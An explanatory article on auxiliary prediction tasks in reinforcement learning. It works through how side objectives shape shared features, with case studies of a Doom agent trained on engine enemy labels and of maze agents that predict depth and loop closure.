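# Auxiliary prediction tasks in reinforcement learning: how supervised and unsupervised side objectives shape what an agent learns

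## What an auxiliary task is and how it changes a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from its environment. An auxiliary task is something extra that the agent learns to predict or control during training, such as how far away the walls are, which action it just took, or whether the next frame of a game will bring points. Designers add the task because learning it changes the network's internal features, and they hope the changed features will make it easier to learn the main task, which is defined by the environment's reward. They usually don't need the answers to the auxiliary task themselves.

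### Reward, return and value

Training proceeds in steps. At step t the agent receives an observation, such as one frame from a game's camera, chooses an action aₜ, and receives a number, the reward rₜ. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of each action a in state s. A good policy looks past the next reward to the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

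Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average choice.

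An agent with a camera rarely sees the whole state. A wall may hide the goal, for example, so the agent needs some memory of earlier frames. Designers either stack the last few observations or use a recurrent network, which carries an internal vector from one step to the next (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Agents commonly learn values by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate V(sₜ) with rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), which is slightly better informed because it includes one real reward. The difference is the TD error, and training adjusts the old estimate to reduce it. Learning is slow when reward is sparse, meaning zero on almost every step, because a reward directly corrects only the estimate for the step just before it. The correction takes many more updates to reach the earlier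 choices that made the reward possible. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem and a partial remedy, the n-step return, which adds up several real rewards before using an estimate, so that one reward directly corrects the estimates for the n steps before it.

### The usual network, and A3C

Most networks in this field have the same basic structure. An encoder turns the observation into a vector, using a stack of convolutional layers if the observation is an image. A recurrent layer, often a long short-term memory (LSTM), combines that vector with information from earlier steps. Its output is called the representation, and small output networks called heads take it as input. The policy head outputs a probability for each action, and the value head outputs a single number.

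Mnih and colleagues trained such networks with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), the algorithm on which much of the early work on auxiliary tasks builds. The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the value estimate. Many copies of the agent run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Each copy acts for a handful of steps and then computes its estimate of the advantage,

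rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ).

The update makes the action the agent took more likely if the estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also moves the value estimate towards the same n-step target. A third term favours more random (higher-entropy) policies, so that the agent does not settle too early on a mediocre policy. The copies of the agent all send their updates to one shared set of weights. Because the copies are in different places at any moment, their data vary enough to keep training stable without a store of old experience.

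Mnih and colleagues report that A3C's policy and value estimate typically share every layer except the outputs, so A3C trains one encoder on two objectives even without an auxiliary task. Both objectives depend on reward. When reward is absent, only the entropy term still provides a steady training signal, and it contains no information about the scene.

### Adding another loss

An auxiliary task adds one more head and one more loss, a number that measures how wrong the head's prediction is. With n such tasks the network minimises

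L = L_RL + λ₁L₁ + … + λₙLₙ

where L_RL is the main reinforcement learning loss and each auxiliary weight λᵢ sets how strongly task i counts. The main loss updates the policy head, the value head and the shared layers beneath them. Each auxiliary loss updates its own head and the shared layers beneath that head, and leaves the policy and value heads alone. The shared layers therefore receive the sum of all the gradients. Placement matters too: a head attached to the encoder, below the recurrent layer, sends no gradient to the memory.

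Researchers choose λ by trial and error. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, set it so that the main and auxiliary losses are roughly equal when training starts. Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, picked a weight for each task by cross-validation and kept it the same across several Atari games.

After training, the designer can usually remove the auxiliary heads, since the policy never uses their outputs. The heads then add computation only during training. In *Extra output biased learning*, Yu and Simmons (1990) listed among the method's advantages for ordinary networks that the extra output units can be removed once the network computes the desired function.

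A network with one weight per part can show the effect. The encoder multiplies its input x by a weight w to produce the representation h = w·x, with x = 1 and w = 0.5. The value head multiplies h by its own weight, which is 0, so every value estimate is 0. When the agent takes a step and gets no reward, the TD error is 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0. The gradient on w is, up to sign, the TD error times the value weight times x, which is also 0, so w stays at 0.5 however many such steps the agent takes.

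Now we attach an auxiliary head with weight 1 and target 2, and set λ to 1. The head predicts 0.5. Half the squared error is ½(0.5 − 2)² = 1.125, and its gradient on w is (0.5 − 2) × 1 × 1 = −1.5. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size, so a step size of 0.1 moves w from 0.5 to 0.65. With λ = 0.1, the same step would move w only to 0.515.

Even a reward would not have changed w immediately. A reward of 1 makes the TD error 1, but the gradient for w is multiplied by the value weight, which is still 0. The first update therefore changes only the value head, and the encoder can change only at the next one. Real networks start from small random weights, so their early value errors are not exactly zero, but those errors mostly reflect the random initialisation and contain almost no information about walls or enemies.

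The arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.65 is better than 0.5. If the main task would work best with w = 0.2, the auxiliary step moved w in the wrong direction, and once the agent receives reward, the two gradients will push w in opposite directions. Echchahed and Castro list this among the weaknesses of the approach, noting that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary task helps the main one and that researchers have not agreed on a definition of a good auxiliary task.

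### Hints, extra outputs and Horde

The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. In 1990, Suddarth and Kergosien proposed training a network on additional outputs, or hints, that share its hidden layer, and Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, cites them among the origins of multitask learning. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) brought many side predictions to reinforcement learning in *Horde*. Their system ran many small learners, called demons, in parallel on one robot. Each demon learned one value function, which predicted, for instance, whether a bump sensor was likely to fire within a few seconds, and each had its own policy, made-up reward and weight vector. All demons used the same features, which learning never changed, so one demon's progress could not improve the features available to another. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised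 Auxiliary Tasks*, point out that Horde therefore learned many predictions without learning a representation. Work that trained a shared encoder on many predictions was still rare in 2016, when Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, counted only two earlier papers on the benefit of auxiliary tasks in deep reinforcement learning.

### What the extra loss is supposed to buy

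The most common argument for auxiliary tasks is that they provide a denser training signal than reward does. An agent may receive reward only once in a thousand steps, but a prediction about the current frame produces an error at every step. Shelhamer and colleagues call such losses "instantaneous and ubiquitous", and Mirowski and colleagues justify their maze tasks on the same grounds.

A denser signal is useful only if the encoder is what limits the agent. Shelhamer and colleagues tested that premise by training an agent on Atari games, erasing the weights of its policy and value heads, and training it again with everything else intact. The agent regained its earlier performance far faster than it had first reached it. This suggests that most of the original training time went into building features and finding the experience needed to build them, and comparatively little into mapping features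 to actions. The experiment does not show that an auxiliary task can supply those features, because the remaining layers had already been trained on reward.

Caruana's experiments with supervised networks provide cleaner evidence on that point. In one experiment, he trained single-task networks to predict steering direction from simulated road images. He trained another network on the same images with eight additional outputs, including the position of the road's edges, the number of lanes and the brightness of the surface, all of which the simulator could compute from its internal variables. The steering error of the network with extra outputs was 15.9% below that of the best single-task network and 27.7% below the single-task average. A steering network does not gather its own data as a reinforcement learning agent does, so this result is a reason to try auxiliary tasks in reinforcement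 learning but does not show that they help there.

Another claimed benefit is regularisation, meaning that extra outputs can stop a network from fitting accidents of its training data. Caruana notes that an output trained on pure noise sometimes improves a network's results on its other outputs, so an improvement does not by itself prove that the content of the auxiliary task was useful. He ran a separate test to rule out such explanations for his own results. The same logic applies in reinforcement learning, where it is better to compare an auxiliary task with a random target than with no target.

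Some researchers also report that auxiliary tasks make training more stable. Mirowski and colleagues found that their basic A3C agent became unstable when they stopped capping large rewards, and that adding depth prediction reduced the instability somewhat.

In one of the failures Caruana reported, adding an extra output to his network for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia made it perform worse on high-risk patients. He advised testing the method on each new problem.

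### Where the target comes from

Every auxiliary loss needs a target, and some targets take more work to obtain than others. A simulator holds variables that never appear on the agent's screen, and a designer can copy them out as labels, such as the lane count in Caruana's road images, the presence of an enemy in a shooting game, or the distance to each wall. People can also label data by hand. For a network that located doorknobs, Caruana used a mouse to click on the features of each door in a robot's photographs.

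Other targets come from the agent's own experience. The agent can learn to predict its next observation, its next reward, or the action that led from one frame to the next, because its records already contain the correct answers.

A pseudo-reward defines something to control rather than something to predict. The designer invents a reward, and an extra head learns which actions would maximise it. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. Predicting how red the next image will be takes no skill, but to make the image redder, the baby must fetch a red object, move in front of one, or cry until a parent brings one. This pseudo-reward needs no outside label because the amount of red can be computed from the image.

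Researchers use the terms "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" inconsistently. Shelhamer and colleagues give formulas for three kinds of learning. Supervised learning fits a prediction f(x) to an annotation y that somebody supplies. Unsupervised learning, in its traditional sense, reconstructs the input x. Self-supervised learning fits f(x) to s(x), a label that a procedure s computes from the input. Shelhamer and colleagues train a network to classify rewards as positive, zero or negative, and call this task self-supervised. Jaderberg and colleagues also train a network to do this, but use "unsupervised" in their title.

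A more important disagreement is over whether predicting depth, the distance from the camera to whatever it sees, counts as supervised. Mirowski and colleagues describe depth prediction in their 3D mazes as self-supervised, yet they call the enemy labels in earlier work on the game Doom supervised because the game engine provided them. Ye and colleagues class depth prediction as supervised because it exposes privileged information, which is available during training but not when the agent is in use.

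Depth prediction can be called unsupervised because no person annotates anything, and the maze environment provides depth as another observation channel, much as a robot might carry a depth sensor. It can also be called supervised because the agent that Mirowski and colleagues trained saw only colour images and could not have produced the correct answers from them. It is more useful to classify tasks by whether the agent's own inputs contain the target. The target of a supervised auxiliary task is then a ground-truth label that the agent could not read from its inputs, whether a simulator, an extra sensor or a person supplied it. An unsupervised, or self-supervised, task has a target that can be computed from the agent's own observations, actions and rewards.

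By this test, predicting depth from colour images is supervised. It would be unsupervised on a robot that routinely uses a depth camera, so whether the task is supervised depends on the agent as well as the target. Ye and colleagues knew that predicting depth made navigation much easier to learn, but they left it out of their tasks because they wanted a method that would work on a real robot as well as in simulation.

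An auxiliary task can use privileged information, which is available during training but not when the network is used, as long as the network predicts that information and doesn't take it as input. Caruana's pneumonia data contain 35 laboratory results that doctors usually obtain only after admitting a patient. A network meant to help decide on admission cannot take these results as inputs, so Caruana used them as extra outputs for the network to predict during training.

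### Through the weights or through the reward

So far, the auxiliary task has affected behaviour only through the shared weights. It changes the features the policy learns from but does not change the reward for any action.

A designer can also feed the auxiliary loss into the reward. If the agent receives its own prediction error as an intrinsic reward, meaning one it generates itself, the policy learns to go where its predictions fail. The agent then collects different data and might reach parts of the environment it would otherwise never see. Shelhamer and colleagues outlined this idea but did not test it. They also suggested that the agent may need to be rewarded for reducing its error rather than for the error itself, because otherwise it could keep returning to something it can never predict.

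Reports of success do not always separate the two effects. Echchahed and Castro write that auxiliary tasks can improve exploration by guiding the agent towards states that are informative for the auxiliary predictions. But the combined loss does not reward the agent for visiting such states. If only the loss changes, an auxiliary task can affect exploration only indirectly, by changing the features that the policy uses, and deliberately guiding the agent towards those states requires changing the reward.

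The two routes are hard to separate while everything trains together, because even slightly different features lead to a different policy, and so to different data. To isolate the start of the process, Shelhamer and colleagues let a random policy play each Atari game for 100,000 transitions, trained the encoder on auxiliary losses over that fixed data set, discarded the auxiliary heads, and then began ordinary reinforcement learning. The auxiliary tasks could not influence the data they learned from, so any advantage had to come from the agent's initial features. On average the agents reached 95% of the best return 1.4 times as fast. The benefit was greatest early in training, while the agent's behaviour still resembled the random play its encoder had trained on.

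Jaderberg and colleagues also train their reward predictor on a sample in which half of the cases contain a reward, far more than the agent actually meets. A value estimate trained on this sample would be much too optimistic. The skewed sample doesn't distort the policy in this way because the agent uses the reward predictor only to shape the encoder.

### Looking inside with a probe

To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers freeze it and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its output, for instance to predict which room the agent is in. A probe is built like an auxiliary head, but its gradient doesn't reach the encoder, so training it doesn't change the representation.

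The one-weight network shows that a probe can succeed on information that the value head doesn't use. Suppose the target is always twice the input. With w frozen at 0.5, a probe with weight 4 predicts the target perfectly, since 4 × 0.5x = 2x. The representation therefore contains the information, but the value head doesn't use it because its weight is 0. A successful probe can establish that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the policy relies on it. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because a more complex classifier might have succeeded.

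Shelhamer and colleagues froze the features of Atari agents that had learned from reward alone and trained new heads on the auxiliary tasks. They compared each head's accuracy with that of a network trained end to end on the same task. On most tasks, accuracy was more than 30% lower with the frozen features. For identifying the agent's own actions, the frozen features reached 56% of the end-to-end network's accuracy in Pong and 81% in Breakout. For predicting reward, they reached 99% in Pong but only 25% in the shooting game BeamRider. The researchers consider this indirect evidence that reward alone tunes features narrowly to the task at hand.

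The agents played well despite that narrowness. In Pong, the A3C baseline scored 21 points, the most the game allows. An agent can therefore play well without features from which a probe can recover a great deal about the environment, at least in a game as simple as Pong. Higher probe accuracy is also no substitute for higher return. However, Echchahed and Castro describe work from 2024 in which linear probes for the reward and for an expert's next action correlated strongly with how well agents later performed. Both quantities are already close to the main task, which may explain the strong correlation.

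## Doom: learning to see enemies from the game engine's labels

A supervised auxiliary task can be as small as predicting a single yes-or-no label. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) gave such a task to an agent that was learning to play the first-person shooter Doom. The label recorded whether an enemy was visible on the screen, and it came from the game engine, the program that runs the game and draws each frame.

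The agent played deathmatches in ViZDoom, a version of Doom adapted for research. In a deathmatch, all players fight each other for a fixed time, and anyone who dies immediately reappears elsewhere on the map. The agent saw only the screen, shrunk to 108 × 60 pixels.

### An agent that fired at random

Lample and Chaplot started from a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). This kind of agent has no policy head. Its network estimates the action value Q for each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, with some random actions during training so that it explores. Training reduces the squared TD error

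L_Q = (rₜ + γ max Q(oₜ₊₁, hₜ, a′) − Q(oₜ, hₜ₋₁, aₜ))²

where o is the observed frame, h is the memory vector of the network's LSTM, and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

This baseline did well in simple scenarios where it could only turn or attack. In deathmatches it fired constantly, whether or not an enemy was in front of it. Lample and Chaplot tried penalizing it for using ammunition, but with a small penalty it kept firing, and with a large one it never fired. They concluded that the agent could not detect enemies accurately, which would explain why neither penalty worked. If the features for a frame with an enemy look much like the features for an empty corridor, a penalty can change how often the agent fires but not when.

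Learning to recognize enemies from reward alone is slow. To score a kill, the agent has to find an enemy, aim, and hit it with a slow-moving rocket, which an agent acting at random rarely does. Even when it succeeds, the reward arrives some time after the frame in which it fired.

### One label, two branches

Lample and Chaplot modified the game engine so that, with every frame, it returned a true-or-false value for whether each kind of object, such as enemies, health packs, weapons and ammunition, was in view. They used only the value for enemies.

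In the modified network, two convolutional layers process the frame, and their output goes to two branches. One branch flattens it into a vector and feeds it to the LSTM, which produces the action values. The other passes it through a fully connected layer of 512 units and then a second fully connected layer with one output per label, in this case a single probability p that an enemy is visible. The loss for this second branch is the cross-entropy,

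L_enemy = −log p if an enemy is visible, and −log(1 − p) if not.

If an enemy is on the screen, the loss is 2.30 when the head outputs p = 0.1 and 0.11 when it outputs p = 0.9. Lample and Chaplot train the network on the combined loss, L_Q + λL_enemy in the notation above. The enemy head branches off before the LSTM, so only the convolutional layers receive gradients from both losses.

The agent uses the label only as a training target, so it doesn't need the label when it plays. Although the enemy is visible on the screen, the task is supervised because the agent's own records do not contain the correct answer.

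A yes-or-no label doesn't indicate where the enemy is, which an agent needs in order to aim. Lample and Chaplot report that the features reaching the LSTM nevertheless often contained enemies' positions. This is probably because convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every point of the image, so a filter that responds to enemies responds most strongly where one is standing, and flattening preserves that location.

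### What the label changed

The most direct evidence is a pair of learning curves. Lample and Chaplot trained the part of the agent that fights with and without the label, on a single known map where the only weapon was a rocket launcher, and plotted its ratio of kills to deaths against training time. After 65 hours, the highest point on the curve was below 2.0 without the label and above 4.0 with it. The gap is wide, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Lample and Chaplot give no average over repeated runs.

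The enemy head reached an accuracy of about 90% within a few hours, while training the whole agent took up to a week. Because detection accuracy correlated with how well the finished agent played, Lample and Chaplot used it to test their settings early. Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of the features at each training step, accuracy levelled off at 70%. They could therefore tell within hours that dropout mattered, and the full learning curves later confirmed it. The 90% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many frames contain an enemy, because a detector that always answered "no" would be right about every frame without one.

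The finished agent, Arnold, also outscored people. In three-minute games against ten of Doom's built-in bots, 20 human players averaged 12.6 kills and 8.3 deaths, while the agent averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths. When people and the agent played each other for five minutes, the people averaged 0.49 kills per death and the agent 1.33. The agent had trained on the map used for these games.

### Sharing layers or adding a detector

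Lample and Chaplot tested whether a separate enemy detector would help the agent. They trained a second network to predict the label and fed its prediction into the LSTM. The agent performed no better than the original baseline, and they concluded that sharing the convolutional layers was decisive.

This is the most informative comparison in the paper because both versions use the same label, but they differ in what information is passed on as well as in whether layers are shared. The separate detector passes on only its prediction of whether an enemy is present, while the shared layers pass on a whole map of features, shaped by the label, from which the LSTM can also extract the enemy's position. Testing a separate network that passed on its full feature map would have shown which difference mattered, but Lample and Chaplot do not report such a test, and they give no scores for the comparison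 they did make.

Later work in Doom shows that information about objects can help as an input when it includes their location. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, gave an agent a segmentation mask, an extra image channel that assigns each pixel to a class such as wall, medical kit or enemy player. On the training map, agents that saw only the colour image averaged 15.2 frags (kills minus suicides). Agents that also received the mask averaged 19.3 when the engine supplied it and 19.2 when a separately trained network predicted it. The mask alone was no better than the colour image alone. Huang's agents used a different learning algorithm and had no recurrent memory, so the result does not contradict Lample and Chaplot's, but it suggests that their separate detector may have failed because it gave the agent so little information.

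Huang, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Combo-Action*, got good results by connecting a separate enemy detector to hand-written routines. They trained the detector on images labelled by the engine to draw a box around each enemy. A fixed routine then turns the agent towards the box and fires, and a Q-network decides how to move only when there is nobody to shoot. In matches that included Arnold, this agent averaged 27.86 frags to Arnold's 6.96. Much of the agent's skill came from the routines. In a comparison of variants of the agent, the best one scored 26.35, and the same variant with its movement routines chosen at random still scored 17.62. The paper's title calls detection an auxiliary task, but the detector shares no layers with the Q-network, so it cannot improve the Q-network's features.

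The ablation therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that this agent gained nothing from receiving a flag for the presence of an enemy as an input but gained a lot from training its existing layers to predict that flag.

### Why stacked frames defeated the label

Lample and Chaplot also trained an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) to predict the label. This network has no LSTM and takes the last few frames together as input. Its detection accuracy never rose above 70%, even with dropout.

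The label describes only the newest frame. A DRQN receives one frame at a time, so its convolutional layers process exactly the image being labelled. In a DQN, the first layer's filters add up contributions from all the stacked frames. If an enemy has just stepped behind a wall, it still appears in the older frames, but the correct answer is already "no". The network must therefore detect enemies without using the older frames, while the Q-learning loss pushes the same filters to use them, since they contain the only information about movement. This conflict between the two losses is an inference, because Lample and Chaplot say only that convolutional layers do not perform well in this setting. Regardless of the cause, how hard a label is to learn can depend on how the network receives its input.

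### What else was in the agent

The system that achieved the scores against people and bots had several parts besides the label, and two of them matter for judging how much the label helped. One is reward shaping, which adds small rewards for intermediate steps. Lample and Chaplot rewarded the agent for picking up items and penalised it for losing health and for shooting. They considered this necessary because kills alone were too rare to learn from.

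The other is a division of labour. When a single network learned the whole game, it tended to stay in one place and wait for enemies. Lample and Chaplot therefore trained a second network, a plain DQN, on maps without enemies. It earned reward for collecting items and for covering distance, and it could only move forward and turn. They tested the fighting network for 15 minutes per map, with and without this navigation network:

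| Maps | Kills, fighting network alone | Kills, with navigation | Kills per death, fighting network alone | Kills per death, with navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known map, rocket launcher only | 167 | 138 | 4.64 | 5.52 |
| Ten training maps, all weapons | 43.0 | 66.8 | 2.83 | 4.58 |
| Three unseen maps, all weapons | 32.0 | 43.0 | 3.12 | 6.94 |

On unseen maps, navigation more than doubled the ratio of kills to deaths, roughly as large a gain as the label produced on the known map. The complete agent's scores therefore cannot show how much the label contributed. The learning curves are better evidence because they compare the same fighting network with and without the label.

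The agent also uses the predicted label during play. At every step the fighting network runs first. If its enemy head detects nobody, or if the agent has run out of ammunition, the navigation network chooses the action instead. Designers can usually discard an auxiliary head after training, but this agent needs it to choose between its two networks. Detection errors also matter more, because if the head misses an enemy, control passes to a network that cannot shoot.

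Arnold came second in both tracks of the 2016 Visual Doom AI Competition, which ranked agents by frags. Chaplot and Lample (2017) report in *Arnold* that it had by far the best ratio of kills to deaths, 33.40 on unknown maps against 3.58 for the next agent. They say this was probably because it crouched, which made it harder to hit but also slower. The organisers, Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), write in *ViZDoom Competitions* that the crouching was hard-coded. They judged that no agent in 2016 came close to human competence, and one of the organisers could still consistently beat every agent entered in 2017.

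For the 2017 contest, the organisers also measured the share of each agent's attacks made while another player was in view, which is almost a direct test of the fault the label was meant to fix. For a slightly modified Arnold, the share was 64.3% on the known map, the best in that track, and 55.2% on unseen maps. Wydmuch and colleagues put the usual human figure close to 100%. Arnold still won the track on unseen maps, by 275 frags to 273. By then it had no separate navigation network, and a fixed rule made it run forward if it stood still for about a second.

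### The cost of engine access

Labels are easy to get in Doom because the engine's code is open. Lample and Chaplot could change it, and later versions of ViZDoom include object labels as a standard feature. The competition allowed entrants to use these labels in training but not during matches, which suits an auxiliary target because it is needed only in training. Simulators can also supply richer labels, including text. The designer still has to decide which label to use, and Lample and Chaplot chose theirs after watching the agent waste its ammunition.

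Without access to the engine, developers have to label frames by hand or find a substitute. TUHO, another agent in the 2016 competition, used an enemy detector trained on manually labelled examples to switch between aiming and navigation. It came third on unknown maps, with 51 frags to Arnold's 164, though the two agents differed in many other ways.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Doom using Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Papoudakis, Chatzidimitriou and Mitkas (2018) replaced the enemy label with a prediction of reward. Their navigation agent lost reward only when it was hurt or killed, so a predicted loss suggested that an enemy was near. A combined agent used this prediction to switch from navigating to fighting, and it played better when it also switched for predicted gains. On two unseen maps it killed more enemies than the fighting agent alone, 5.89 against 4.99 and 12.94 against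 10.23. On the four training maps it did no better, and on one of them it killed only 7.57 against the fighting agent's 14.7. Papoudakis and colleagues did not compare their signal with the engine's label.

More experience can also make up for a missing label. *Sample Factory* (2020) describes a system that can train Doom agents on billions of steps within hours. Its agents received the screen and status readings such as health and ammunition, but no enemy label. They beat the built-in bots in every deathmatch, by an average of 80.5 frags to 12.6. They played on different maps with a different algorithm and a much larger set of actions, so the result does not show how much faster they would have learned with a label.

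## 3D mazes: predicting depth and revisited places

The enemy label in Doom gave the encoder one bit of information per frame. In 2017, Mirowski and colleagues used a much richer target in 3D mazes, consisting of 64 distances per frame and a yes-or-no label for whether the agent had returned to an earlier location. Their experiments also address questions that the Doom results left open, such as where in the network to attach an auxiliary head and whether an agent gains more from predicting extra information than from receiving it.

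### Five mazes

The mazes run on DeepMind Lab (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016), a research platform that uses the engine of the shooter Quake III Arena. The agent sees an 84 × 84 colour image in first-person view. It has eight actions, which turn it by a small angle or accelerate it in some direction. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and sends the agent to a random new starting place to find the goal again, until time runs out. Apples (1 point) and strawberries (2 points) encourage it to explore.

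Four of the mazes differ in size and in whether the goal moves between episodes. The small ones measure 5 × 10 squares and allow 3,600 steps per episode, and the large ones measure 9 × 15 and allow 10,800. In Static 1 (small) and Static 2 (large), the goal never moves, so an agent can store the route in its weights during training. In Random Goal 1 (small) and Random Goal 2 (large), the goal moves only at the start of each episode. A good agent explores until it finds the goal, remembers the location, and goes straight back after each restart within the episode.

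The fifth maze, the I-maze, imitates the T-shaped mazes of rodent experiments. The agent starts in a central corridor with two arms at each end. The goal is hidden in an alcove in one of the four arms, so the agent can return to it directly only if it remembers which arm.

The static mazes required little memory. In Static 1, an A3C agent with no recurrent layer scored 83% of a professional game player's points.

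### The agent

The plain recurrent baseline is an A3C agent with a convolutional encoder and one LSTM. Mirowski and colleagues built their navigation agent by stacking a second LSTM on the first and adding three inputs. The lower LSTM receives the image features and the last reward. The upper LSTM also receives the agent's last action and its velocity, six numbers describing how it moves and turns relative to its own body. The policy and value heads sit on the upper LSTM. They thought the lower LSTM might learn to associate rewards with what the agent sees and pass this on as context to the upper one.

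### Depth in eight bands

To draw a frame, the engine computes the distance to the surface at each pixel and stores it as a number from 0 to 255. Mirowski and colleagues crop this depth image to remove most of the floor and ceiling and shrink it to 4 rows of 16 values. They divide each value by 255, raise it to the tenth power, and sort the result into eight bands with boundaries at 0.05, 0.175, 0.3, 0.425, 0.55, 0.675 and 0.8.

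Raising depth to the tenth power assigns most of the bands to distant surfaces. Stored values up to 188 all fall in the nearest band, and the other seven bands cover 189 to 255. For example, 180 becomes 0.03, in the nearest band; 240 becomes 0.545, in the fifth; and 250 becomes 0.82, in the farthest.

The depth head has one hidden layer of 128 units and 64 outputs, one per position, each giving a probability for every depth band. The loss at position i is −log pᵢ(bᵢ), where bᵢ is the correct band. A head that assigns equal probability to all eight bands has a loss of log 8 ≈ 2.08 at each position. The encoder therefore receives 64 errors per frame, whether or not the agent has found a reward.

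Mirowski and colleagues chose a coarse depth grid because they didn't need accurate depth maps and wanted a task that the network could learn faster than the main task, with little extra computation. They expected this task to produce features that help the agent avoid obstacles and plan a few steps ahead.

The depth-prediction head sits on the convolutional encoder in the version called D1 and on the upper LSTM in D2.

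### Recognising a place

The other task comes from robotics, where a robot often has to build a map while working out its own position on it. A loop closure happens when the robot returns to a place it has already mapped.

To compute the label, Mirowski and colleagues add up the agent's velocity from step to step, which gives an estimated position pₜ. The label at time t is "yes" if two conditions hold:

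- at some earlier time t′, the agent was within 1 square of pₜ
- at some time between t′ and t, it was more than 2 squares from pₜ.

Without the second condition, the label would almost always be "yes", because the agent is always close to where it was a moment ago. With it, the label is "yes" if the agent walks three squares into a dead end and comes back to the entrance, and "no" if it stands still or continues down a new corridor.

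An agent can't tell from a single frame whether it has been somewhere before, so the loop-closure head takes its input from the upper LSTM. In the large maze with a moving goal, an agent with this head detected loops with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 penalises both missed loops and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Some false alarms came when the agent was a few squares away from a real loop.

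The loop prediction task is unsupervised because its label can be computed from velocities the agent already receives, whereas the depth values come from the renderer. The published paper's abstract no longer calls either task self-supervised.

### What each task added

Mirowski and colleagues compare agents mainly by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner or ends at a higher score. The table gives this area for the navigation agent with different auxiliary heads. The last column gives the D2 agent's final score as a percentage of the professional player's.

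| Maze | No auxiliary task | D1 | D2 | D1 and D2 | D1, D2 and loop closure | D2 score, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 143.3 | 196.7 | 203.5 | 197.2 | 199.9 | not given |
| Static 1 | 60.1 | 103.2 | 104.3 | 100.3 | 102.3 | 125 |
| Static 2 | 59.9 | 153.1 | 157.6 | 151.6 | 156.1 | 116 |
| Random Goal 1 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 91 |
| Random Goal 2 | 37.0 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 59 |

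Depth prediction helped in every maze. D2 increased the area under the learning curve by 42% in the I-maze and 163% in Static 2, and more than doubled it in Random Goal 2. The plain recurrent baseline reached 103% and 91% of the human score in the two static mazes, but only 61% and 33% in the mazes with moving goals.

Predicting loop closure added very little once the agent was predicting depth. Adding it to the two depth heads raised the area by 1% to 5%, and in all five mazes the agent with all three heads did slightly worse than the agent with D2 alone. The paper's tables don't include an agent that predicts loop closure without depth, so we can't tell whether the task is redundant with depth prediction or not useful at all.

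There is also no control agent with a random target. The closest is an agent that predicted reward instead of depth. It did worse than D2 in all five mazes, so the choice of target matters.

In Random Goal 2, the largest maze, predicting depth seems to have made the agent better at moving and searching but not at remembering the goal. The best D2 agent took 15.4 seconds on average to find the goal for the first time in an episode and 15.0 seconds for each return. It still scored about twice as much as the best plain recurrent agent, which took 21.5 seconds and then 29.7. In Random Goal 1, the best D2 agent did remember the goal's location, taking 14.0 seconds to find it the first time and 7.1 seconds for each return.

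That would fit two further tests in which finding a route hardly matters. In one, the agent collects apples and avoids lemons in an open arena. In the other, it has to walk past a lemon to reach a melon. In both, an agent that also predicted depth did better than the plain navigation agent.

### Where to attach the head

D2 beat D1 in every maze. The difference was at most 4% in the static mazes and the I-maze, but 23% and 24% in the two Random Goal mazes.

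The D1 head sends its gradient only into the convolutional layers, as Lample and Chaplot's enemy head did in Doom. The D2 head also sends its gradient through the recurrent layers, and Mirowski and colleagues credit its advantage to the structure this gives those layers. Depth can be estimated from a single frame, without memory, but a D2 head can succeed only if the upper LSTM's output, which the policy also uses, contains the layout of the scene. With D1, the encoder may represent the layout well, but the LSTM still learns how to use it from reward alone. This would explain why placement mattered most in the Random Goal mazes, where the agent depends more on its memory, although it doesn't explain the small difference in the I-maze.

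Using both heads was worse than using D2 alone in every maze. Mirowski and colleagues do not explain why. They drew the weight for D1 from 3.33, 10 and 33 and the weight for D2 from 1, 3.33 and 10, so adding D1 may have trained the encoder too heavily on depth.

### Depth as a target and as an input

In Random Goal 1, Mirowski and colleagues gave one agent depth as a fourth image channel instead of having it predict depth. This agent learned more slowly than the agents that had to predict it.

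The agent that receives depth as an input does worse despite having strictly more information, because only reward teaches the network to use the depth channel. In the one-weight network described earlier, a second input would have its own weight, and neither weight would change while the value head's weight was 0. A depth target trains the encoder from the first frame to extract geometry from colour, so the finished agent doesn't need a depth sensor.

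The evidence for this comparison is thin, because it comes from learning curves in a single maze. Those curves measure how quickly agents learn under sparse reward, and don't show that depth is a poor input in general. Extra inputs can help, as a segmentation mask did for Huang's Doom agents.

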